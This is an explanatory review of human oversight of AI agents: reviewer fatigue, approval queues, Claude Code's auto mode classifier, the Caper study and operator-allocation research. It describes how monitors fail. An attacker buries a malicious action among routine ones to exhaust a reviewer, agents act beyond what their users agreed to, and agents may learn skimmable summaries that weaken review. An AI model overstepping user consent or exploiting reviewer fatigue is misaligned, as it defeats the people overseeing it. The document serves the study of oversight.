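A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action in the first 25. The catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and to a fifth by the 65th, where it stays.

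Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones that use up attention.

| Capacity | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer gets everything |
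|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simpler case shows why safety peaks when the reviewer sees fewer than 100% of actions. Suppose agents propose 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and software flags 40 as risky, including nine of the ten. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees only the flagged actions catches between eight and nine dangerous ones on average. The same reviewer catches between five and six on average when shown all 100, because many of the dangerous actions come up late.

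Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer still has capacity left and catches the malicious action. At that rate, the attacker needs about 100 routine actions before the attack starts to succeed.

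Turan says the fatigue curve is an assumption that no one has fitted to data from real people, and that the peak follows directly from it. The model also doesn't represent time, so the reviewer never recovers, and a request counts the same whether it arrives alone or with nine others.

Anthropic's figures suggest a much lower reliability curve. If reliability starts at 17%, falls steadily to 5% over 50 requests and then stays there, the reviewer in the simple case catches about 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions with 40 requests and 0.8 with 100. Sending fewer requests is still better, but the reviewer misses about nine of the ten either way. The number of requests matters much more for reviewers who are good at spotting danger when fresh.

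### A reviewer who saves time

In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, even a reviewer who never tires skips more checks as the queue grows, because each minute of review then costs more in delay to others. If every minute also removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the best time to spend on an item is

review time = ln(effectiveness × loss × chance of error / cost of a minute) / effectiveness.

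If this is negative, the reviewer skips the check. Otherwise, the reviewer stops when another minute of their time is worth more than the reduction in risk it would bring.

For the agent with the database table, suppose a minute of the engineer's time is worth 1 unit, plus half a unit for each other agent waiting. Suppose also that each minute of review removes about 63% of the remaining risk, an effectiveness of 1.

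| Other requests waiting | Time spent on the review | Chance that a harmful deletion goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 seconds | 2% |
| 2 | 55 seconds | 4% |
| 4 | 31 seconds | 6% |
| 6 | 13 seconds | 8% |
| 8 | none | 10% |

With eight others waiting, the engineer should approve the deletion unread. The agent has then waited in line for nothing.

The effect is worst when risky work is common, because risky work also lengthens the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two teams that receive drafts at the same rate, but the second team gets more error-prone ones. Those drafts need longer reviews and more repairs, so the second team has less time to spare. The first team checks any draft with more than a 10.6% chance of an error, while the second checks only those above 32.9%. By their formula, a draft with a 50% chance of an error gets 46 minutes of review from the first team and 13 from the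 second. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on reviewers correctly weighing the delay to everyone. Under pressure to clear the queue, they might cut their reviews even further.

In Turan's model, the reviewer gets worse through a long, quiet shift and stays worse when the queue clears, whereas in Bartolucci and Vivo's model the reviewer recovers as soon as the queue is short. An experiment could tell the models apart by giving people the same total number of prompts but showing some of them a longer list of waiting requests. Anthropic's results fit Turan's model but don't test Bartolucci and Vivo's.

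### Speed after a busy spell

Older models of human operators ask how recent work affects speed. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe the operator by a number x between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ,

where b is 1 while the operator works and 0 during rest, and τ sets how long past work continues to matter. The number is in effect a running average of utilization, and the time a task takes depends on its value when the task begins. The model draws on the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology, which holds that people perform better as they become more alert, up to a point, and then worse. In an earlier experiment, Savla and Frazzoli found that task times followed a U shape. People were slow when they had little to do, faster at moderate load, and slow again when overworked.

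They prove that software can then help by holding tasks back. When the operator becomes free, the software should release the next task only if x is at or below a threshold. If high utilization slows people down steeply enough, this rule lets the operator keep up with more tasks than they could by working without a break.

Suppose the engineer takes 3 minutes per review when working without pauses, but 2 minutes when busy only 80% of the time. The engineer then answers 20 requests an hour without pauses, and 24 with 12 minutes of each hour free.

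Frazzoli and Savla (2012) developed the approach into a method for managing operators' tasks. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys later versions, including one where the operator's speed keeps changing during a task. In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022), the operator also chooses, with a recommendation from software, how thoroughly to do each task or whether to skip it, and incurs a penalty for every task that waits.

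The original model covers speed but not accuracy, so it is a poor guide to approvals, where a reviewer may be fast because they are alert or because they have stopped reading. The case for rest would be stronger if rest also improved accuracy.

### How auto mode decides

If people miss most dangers in a stream of routine prompts, software could handle the routine ones. Auto mode also decides on the risky ones.

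Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers of agent actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions the user has allowed through narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow the action.

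The classifier has two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second reasons about the same information at more length. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results of earlier actions, which might contain hostile instructions.

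The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

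When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and in an unattended run it stops at that point instead.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to attack the classifier with synthetic examples. The resulting changes cut the classifier's miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But the same models resisted nearly all such attacks even without permission checks, so that test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

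### Harm that the command doesn't show

An outside test was less favourable. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead an agent to do harm. The agent did harm in 14.8% of them, compared with 19.7% when it needed no approval. In another 102 tasks, they hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, and auto mode reduced the rate of harm only from 71.6% to 62.7%. Their classifier used a different model from the one Anthropic had described, so the figures may not match the product's performance.

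Such harm often isn't visible from the command alone. A command that clears old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on a file it calls. Wu and colleagues built an approver that judged commands without seeing their effects, and it blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked the same as dangerous ones. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed. Harm on the hidden-danger tasks fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. Caper can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a message already sent, so it has to cut the copy off from the network.

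A person who reads only the command has the same problem as the classifier, so showing people the effects might improve their reviews too, though this test used only software as the approver. The survey of 203 developers gives tentative support, since those who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review.

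### Fewer requests, longer reviews

Screening reduces the number of requests. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a similar filter in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

But the remaining requests are harder, so an average review may take longer. If screening raises the neglect time of the ten agents in the running example from 18 minutes to 162, the finite-source formula gives these results.

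| | Requests per hour | Utilization | Mean reply time | Agents at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening, 2-minute reviews | 25 | 83% | 6 minutes | 7.5 |
| Screening, 2-minute reviews | 3.7 | 12% | 2.2 minutes | 9.9 |
| Screening, 10-minute reviews | 3.3 | 55% | 19 minutes | 9.0 |

If the remaining reviews take ten minutes each, the engineer has far more free time and more agents are working, but each request waits three times as long as before. The engineer may also use the free time to start more agents, which would lengthen the wait again.

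Screening also makes dangerous actions a larger share of what the person reviews. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would flag about 40 harmless ones and eight of the ten dangerous ones. One in six flagged actions would be dangerous, which should make it easier for the reviewer to stay alert. But if the reviewer approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, about seven of the eight would still go ahead, so screening and review together would stop only about one of the ten. Auto mode avoids this by sending most blocked actions back to the agent instead of to a person, though no person looks at the two dangerous actions the classifier missed.

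### The case for keeping people in practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object to treating poor human review as fixed. They argue that developers have designed agents around the agents' needs and left people with more information than anyone could follow, and that overseeing such systems wears down the abilities oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. An overseer who sees three requests an hour, all of them hard, is similarly unpractised and unprepared, and may also have lost the situation awareness needed to judge them.

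Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewer fatigue could make the agents worse. If developers train agents on user approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as success. Agents may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens the next review.

Mitchell and colleagues would let software check properties that need no judgement and keep people for the rest. Deciding whether a user has consented to an action takes judgement, and this is where auto mode's classifier most often goes wrong. Anthropic partly agrees. It calls auto mode arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The two disagree mainly over whether people can keep up careful review under better conditions. Neither source settles this. Anthropic's experiment tested how people typically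 click through prompts. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

One of their proposals would at least let a company measure whether its reviewers still catch bad actions. The company could plant known errors among real requests, much as Anthropic's experimenters planted a command, and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. One planted request an hour would take the engineer two minutes and give 40 results in a working week, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches nine in ten from one who catches half. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate performance.

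They also recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, which are harder to fit into a queue. If the engineer with ten unscreened agents takes half an hour off, eight or nine of them will be waiting by the end. In the calculation above, a hurried reviewer should approve the database deletion unread once about that many are waiting. The break is more likely to help if a second person answers requests in the meantime.

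## How much does coordination save?

The fourth view predicts that agents lose a lot by deciding alone. In its simplest model, they lose the whole $92 an hour that coordinated agents would gain. But agents in that model can only ask the supervisor or go without an answer. The loss could be much smaller for agents that can also look for an answer themselves or get on with other work.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) measures the benefit of coordination most directly. It compares a program that coordinates the agents with one that ignores the delay they cause one another.

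### Agents that search, work or ask

Each agent in the model has one task and lacks one fact. For example, an agent buying supplies for a manager may not know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. Part of its task, such as working out each supplier's total price, doesn't depend on that fact.

In each period, an agent can either search existing records once or do one unit of its other work. It can also send its question to the overseer and carry on, withdrawing the question if a search succeeds first. The overseer is available in each period with probability a and, when available, answers at most one question. A central controller makes all the decisions, including which question the overseer answers.

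The records contain the fact with probability p. If they do, each search finds it with probability α. Every failed search makes it less likely that the fact is there at all, so after k failures the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance falls from 30% for the first search to 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth.

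The controller tries to minimize the sum of four costs. Each period in which a task is unfinished costs w, and each search costs c. Sending a question costs κ, for the interruption, and an answer costs η, for the overseer's time. An agent that withdraws its question before the overseer answers therefore incurs κ but not η.

### When to ask and when to stop looking

For a single agent with no other work left, Wang, Liu and Wang prove that the best plan has two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. The agent searches until it reaches the first threshold and then asks. While its question is open and the overseer is away, it keeps searching as long as

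q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by what a success would save, which is the overseer's time and an average wait of 1/a periods.

Suppose each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, each answer 1 and each search 0.1, and the overseer is available half the time. A successful search then saves 3, which is 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected delay. With the chances of success above, a fifth search saves about 0.13 on average and a sixth about 0.07. The sixth saves less than the 0.1 penalty for searching, so an agent with an open question should stop after five failures.

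The other threshold depends on the penalty for interrupting the overseer. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. It should ask after one failure if the penalty is 3, and after three failures if it is 8. If the penalty is 60, it should search six times before asking. An agent already waiting for an answer would stop searching sooner, because a success would no longer avoid the interruption.

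### Why a well-run agent may ask more

Having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, and one search settles whether they do. A period of delay, a question and an answer cost 1 each, a search costs 0.1, and the overseer is again available half the time. The formulas in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* give these expected costs.

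| | Search first, ask if the search fails | Ask first, search if the overseer is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work would have to wait while the overseer answers, so it may as well search first and perhaps avoid interrupting the overseer. If it has a unit of work left, it can do that work while the overseer answers, but searching first would delay the work by a period.

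Asking first uses more of the overseer's time than searching first. When the agent asks first, the overseer is there half the time and answers at once. Otherwise the agent searches, and half of those searches fail, so the overseer has to answer in 75% of cases. When the agent searches first, the overseer has to answer in only 50%.

Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect. Some tools treat a question as a handover, after which the agent stops searching. Under that rule, the agent with one unit of work searches first, because its cost is 3.60 if it does and 4.00 if it asks immediately. If it can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question, it asks immediately, at a cost of 3.55. Compared with searching first, finishing sooner saves 0.75 and searching less saves 0.05, but questions add 0.50 and answers add 0.25.

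Letting agents withdraw questions can leave the overseer with more to answer, even though each withdrawal removes one from the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang checked how often this happens when agents can search repeatedly. Withdrawal lowered the cost of a single task in every setting they tried, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, but raised the expected number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings. An extra unit of other work raised the number of answers in at least 88% of settings.

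They conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. This assumes that η covers the full burden of an answer, including any effect on the overseer's later reviews.

### A third task that reverses the order

Suppose three agents are each buying something for the same manager. They have finished their other work, and the manager is always available but answers one question per period. A question and its answer cost 0.05 each, and a search costs 0.01. One search is enough to determine whether the records contain the fact.

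| Purchase | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 4 | 75% |
| Routine | 1 | 10% |
| Minor | 0.5 | 0% |

We first consider only the urgent and routine purchases. While the manager answers one agent, the other can search. The first period costs 5 in delay, 0.10 for the question and answer, and 0.01 for the search, or 5.11 in total.

- If the manager answers the urgent question first, the routine agent's search fails 90% of the time, and finishing that task then costs another 1.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10.
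- If the manager answers the routine question first, the urgent agent's search fails 25% of the time, and finishing that task costs another 4.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.14.

The urgent question should therefore go first, though the margin is narrow. Adding the minor purchase raises the cost of the first period to 5.61 and gives the manager another question that no search can answer.

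- With the urgent question first, there is a 90% chance that both other purchases still need the manager, which costs 2.20, and a 10% chance that only the minor one does, which costs 0.60. The total is 7.65.
- With the routine question first, there is a 75% chance that only the minor purchase is left, at 0.60, and a 25% chance that the urgent one is left too, at 5.20. The total is 7.36.

Now the routine question should go first. The urgent agent will probably find its own answer, which frees the manager to handle the minor purchase in the second period. Wang, Liu and Wang use this example to prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always put the right question first.

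The proof doesn't establish how often such scores fail, but they seem to fail rarely. In 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of the sets and changed which question should come first in 0.8%.

### The price of shared attention

With more than a few tasks, computing the best plan exactly takes too long, because each new task multiplies the number of situations to consider. Wang, Liu and Wang approximate it from smaller problems that a computer can solve exactly. For each pair of tasks i and j, they define the pairwise price of shared attention as

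price = V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j).

V(i, j) is the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share an overseer, and V(i) and V(j) are their lowest expected costs when each has its own. The price is the expected cost that sharing adds.

If neither agent can find the fact it needs and neither has other work, sharing the overseer adds an average loss equal to the smaller of the two tasks' losses per period of delay, divided by a, the fraction of periods in which the overseer is available. Suppose the overseer is available half the time and the tasks lose 4 and 1 per period. The task that loses 1 should wait, and sharing makes it wait two more periods on average, so the added loss is 2.

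The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the whole team's remaining cost by adding the cost of each task alone to an extra cost for each pair of agents. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected remaining cost. When an agent finds its fact, the extra costs for its pairs disappear, so the policy counts the time a search may free for other agents as a benefit of that search. Naor's toll also makes a decision reflect the delay to others, but the pairwise cost varies with which other agents need the overseer, and no agent is charged for it.

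The policy is optimal when at most two facts are missing. When no search can succeed, it costs at most twice the minimum.

Estimates of delay for pairs of questions can miss crowding that only appears in larger groups. Suppose twelve agents each have one question and nine periods of other work, and the overseer can answer one question per period. Any two questions could wait almost until the end of that work without delaying either task, but all twelve could not. Every pairwise estimate is therefore zero at first, and a policy that postpones questions whenever its estimate shows no difference would do 43% worse than the best plan. The policy becomes optimal in this example if the overseer answers a question whenever there is a tie, which is the rule Wang, Liu and Wang use.

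### Savings in small and large teams

Wang, Liu and Wang tested the policy on 864 sets of three or four tasks, small enough for them to compute the minimum cost exactly. They compared it with three simple rules and, most informatively, with a congestion-blind policy that works the same way but sets every price to zero.

| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case | Average saving from coordinating instead |
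|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
| Congestion-blind | 1.2% | 21% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% | 18% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43% | 138% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% | 31% |

Coordination saves little on average in a small team whose agents already sensibly weigh searching against asking, though it saved 17.4% in one case. It helps most when the penalty for searching is high. With four tasks and no other work, the average saving was 3.9% when each search carried a penalty of 1.5 and close to zero when the penalty was 0.1. Agents search anyway when the penalty is low. When it is high, the congestion-blind policy has them search too little because it doesn't account for how leaving the overseer free benefits other agents. In those high-penalty cases, agents made an average of 1.5 searches per set under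 this policy, compared with 2.7 under the coordinating policy.

In simulations of larger sets, the average saving rose with team size, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, and reached 19.9% in one set. With 48 tasks, the overseer also gave about five fewer answers. These averages come from only eight sets of each size, but the theory predicts this rise because more tasks compete for the same person.

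Even 12% is far below the total loss in the fourth view, and differences in measurement and setup help explain the gap. The percentages here are shares of the whole cost, including work and delay that no policy could avoid, while the loss in the fourth view is a share of only the gain from asking. The tasks here also form a fixed batch in which each agent asks at most once, so new requests don't keep arriving until asking is no longer worthwhile.

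The third difference is that the congestion-blind policy still has a central controller, which sends at most one new question per period and chooses the order of the answers. Agents that decided alone would have neither advantage. The 1.1% is therefore the value of adding prices to a system that already coordinates in other ways, and the full value of coordination may be higher. The 18% saving over always asking doesn't measure that full value either, because agents that always ask never search.

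The coordinating policy also needs estimates of a, p and α. When Wang, Liu and Wang tested it with wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the minimum, but in the worst case its cost was 10.3% above the minimum. When the estimate made the overseer seem less available than they were, the congestion-blind policy did slightly better, because the coordinating policy put too high a value on the overseer's attention.

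### A test with language-model agents

In a second test, language models carried out the tasks. Each agent had to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the agent didn't know. It picked out the valid quotes from a list that included drafts and outdated offers, then calculated each supplier's total cost. A search gave the agent six documents, at least five of which were decoys, such as an old version of the requirement or a supplier's own recommendation. A script acted as the overseer and always returned the correct limit.

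The agents worked in sets of four. Wang, Liu and Wang ran ten sets in each of four settings.

| Overseer available | Cost of a search | Cost, coordinating | Cost, congestion-blind | Average saving | Saving the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
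| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 11.2% | 9.4% |

When the overseer was always free and searching was expensive, both policies simply asked one question per period, so there was nothing to save.

The largest saving came when the overseer was scarce and the cost of searching was high. A first search had a 24% chance of success. For a single agent, a success would save the 0.5 cost of an answer and an average wait of four periods, so a search was worth about 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.1, less than its cost of 1.5. But if another agent also needed the overseer, a success could spare that agent about four periods too, raising the search's value to about 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.0. The coordinating policy therefore made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set, while the congestion-blind policy made no searches and asked all four questions.

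The 11.2% saving is weak evidence by itself. It comes from only ten sets, and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, mainly because the saving depended on when the overseer happened to be available. The standard error is therefore nearly 9 points, too large to rule out a saving of zero. The prediction of 9.4%, from 5,000 simulated sets, is more reliable, and it applies here because the agents made no mistakes. They chose the right supplier all 640 times and correctly judged all 367 packets of documents.

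For the same reason, the test adds little to the simulations. The language models read documents and did sums, but the policies determined when each agent should search or ask. The test doesn't show whether language models would make those choices well on their own.

### A model without timeouts

An agent in the model that lacks a fact it needs can search, do other work or wait, but it can't give up and act on a guess or take a fallback action. The model therefore has no timeouts. This is its most important limitation on the question of timeouts, because its results can't show whether the timeouts that are best for each agent overload their shared overseer. Agents can withdraw questions, but this differs from letting them expire because an agent withdraws a question only after finding the answer.

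Adding a fallback could raise or lower the savings. An agent that could guess safely would leave the queue when the overseer was busy, leaving less congestion for a controller to manage. But wrong guesses could create repair work for the overseer. Wang, Liu and Wang suggest studying guesses that may need rework as a next step, along with searches that can return a wrong answer.

They also point out that people tend to answer several questions in one session, whereas the model's overseer comes and goes at random from one period to the next. With a more realistic overseer, having questions ready when a session begins would matter more.

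### Priority scores for robots

Robotics researchers have tried simpler ways to share an operator. One is to score each robot and help those with the highest scores. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies delivery robots that travel through a series of waypoints and sometimes get stuck until an operator helps. An operator can also take over a robot that is still moving, which may get it to its next waypoint sooner.

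The score is a Whittle index. If there were a charge for each moment of an operator's time, a robot's index would be the charge at which help stopped being worthwhile. A robot with a higher index gains more from help now, so two operators would go to the two robots with the highest positive indices.

Software can calculate each robot's indices in advance without considering the other robots, so adding a robot doesn't require recalculating the rest. With nine robots and three operators, choosing which robots to help took about two millionths of a second, while a method that looked two steps ahead for the whole team took about a minute.

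In Dahiya and colleagues' simulations of up to four robots and two operators, the indices performed within a factor of 1.13 of the best possible plan. The gap widened as the number of robots per operator rose. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, the indices did better than several other quick methods. The worst of these was to help only robots that were already stuck, chosen at random, which is roughly what an overseer does when answering requests in no particular order.

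An index, which scores each task, exists only if raising the rent charged for help never increases the amount of help that is best for a robot. This condition held in at least 94% of randomly generated cases. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that such scores can't always be optimal in their model, but they found reversals in only 2% of cases. A good score would therefore probably capture most of the benefit when the only choice is whose question to answer first. Their policy saved the most by accounting for how much one agent's search would help the others, which a separate score for each task can't measure.

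Scheduling is hard even without uncertainty. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) assume that the scheduler knows exactly how long each task takes with and without the operator. Finding the schedule that finishes all the robots' missions soonest is still NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Their practical method starts with a rough schedule, finds the tasks that hold it up and removes those blocks one by one.

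### Bidding for help

The indices assume the operator's ability is known. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, since people differ in skill and attention. At each step, every robot calculates how much better it would do with the operator in control than on its own, and bids that amount. The highest bidder gets help, and the others carry on alone. The robots then use the outcome to update a shared estimate of the operator's ability.

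Each robot plans as if the operator were always available, so it ignores both congestion and what the other robots might learn from its turn. If one robot learns that the operator is good at narrow doorways, every robot that faces a doorway benefits. Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus to bids that would reduce uncertainty about the operator. In two simulated settings, their method did better than both Dahiya and colleagues' method and planning for all the robots together under a time limit, and the bonus improved results further.

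The bids account for what robots might learn from one another but ignore the delays they cause. The auction serves the robot with the most to gain first. Like the congestion-blind policy, however, it gives robots no incentive to solve their own problems to keep the operator free.

### When software chooses whom to help

All these methods assume that the person can switch to whichever agent the software picks without slowing down. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments, reported in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Volunteers with no experience of robots searched a simulated building for disaster victims in 15-minute sessions, and also had to rescue robots that broke down.

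In the first experiment, 30 people each controlled six robots under three conditions: no alarms, a panel that showed every broken robot, and alarms that appeared one at a time in order of arrival. All the breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so in theory the order should have made no difference. People found about the same number of victims in all three conditions. But with the full panel, they took 16% less time to turn to a robot that had a victim in view than they did when alarms appeared one at a time. Only the full panel led them to breakdowns significantly faster than no alarms.

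In the second experiment, 30 people were given eight robots and four kinds of breakdown that took different amounts of time to fix. Handling the shortest job first gets the most jobs done in a given time. If three repairs take six, two and one minutes, someone who starts with the shortest has finished two after five minutes, while someone who starts with the longest has finished none. Software that showed only the quickest repair should therefore have done best.

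| Alarms | Breakdowns fixed | Victims missed |
|---|---|---|
| All visible, person chooses | 17.8 | 15 |
| One at a time, shortest first | 17.0 | 13 |
| One at a time, in order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 |

People who chose the order themselves fixed slightly more breakdowns than those who followed the theoretically best order, though the difference was not significant. They did clearly better than those who took alarms in order of arrival. The arrival-order group also took about 50% longer to mark a victim's position after selecting a robot with the victim in view, which suggests they had lost track of where their robots were.

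People who used the full panel also missed the most victims and reported the most frustration, perhaps because they had to monitor all the robots and choose between them. Showing the shortest job first was never the worst option on these measures, so the order itself may have helped, but losing the choice of robot may have cancelled the benefit. Lewis and colleagues suggest that when people can't choose the next robot, they have to work out its situation from scratch each time.

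### A schedule to follow or ignore

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar problem with a more elaborate schedule. Operators sent robots into a simulated building to fetch objects and had to get them out within eight minutes. The score was the number of objects fetched minus the number of robots left inside.

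In a first study with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Operators with eight robots could have left two idle, but only three people did. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out. Crandall and colleagues used these data to compute which robots an operator should attend to in each minute, and predicted that following this schedule would raise the score with eight robots by nearly three points.

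Twelve new people then tried three versions with eight robots. In one they chose robots freely, in another they saw the recommended robots highlighted, and in the third they pressed a button and got the robot assigned by the schedule. The button version had the lowest average score, but the differences weren't significant. Eight of the twelve liked it least, although people rated their workload lower with it. Eight preferred the highlighted recommendations, which they followed about 60% of the time. Some said the highlights helped them notice robots they would have missed.

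The dictated schedule fell short partly because people took 1.6 seconds longer to deal with each robot than in the first study. The predictions from Crandall and colleagues' model fit the results once they put in the longer times. They also had to correct for a computer upgrade between the studies, which had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive and cut the time for one of the operator's tasks from 20 seconds to 15. They conclude that software should guide operators' attention and leave the final choice to them.

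Both sets of experiments were small, and the volunteers had only brief training. A fixed order may also do less harm to approval reviews than to robot rescues, since a well-written request includes the background the reviewer needs. But small delays add up when many agents share one person. In the running example with ten agents that stop when they ask, suppose a fixed order made each 2-minute review 12 seconds longer. The finite-source formula shows that the mean reply time would rise from 6 minutes to 7.3, and the average number of agents at work would fall by about 5%, from 7.5 to 7.1.
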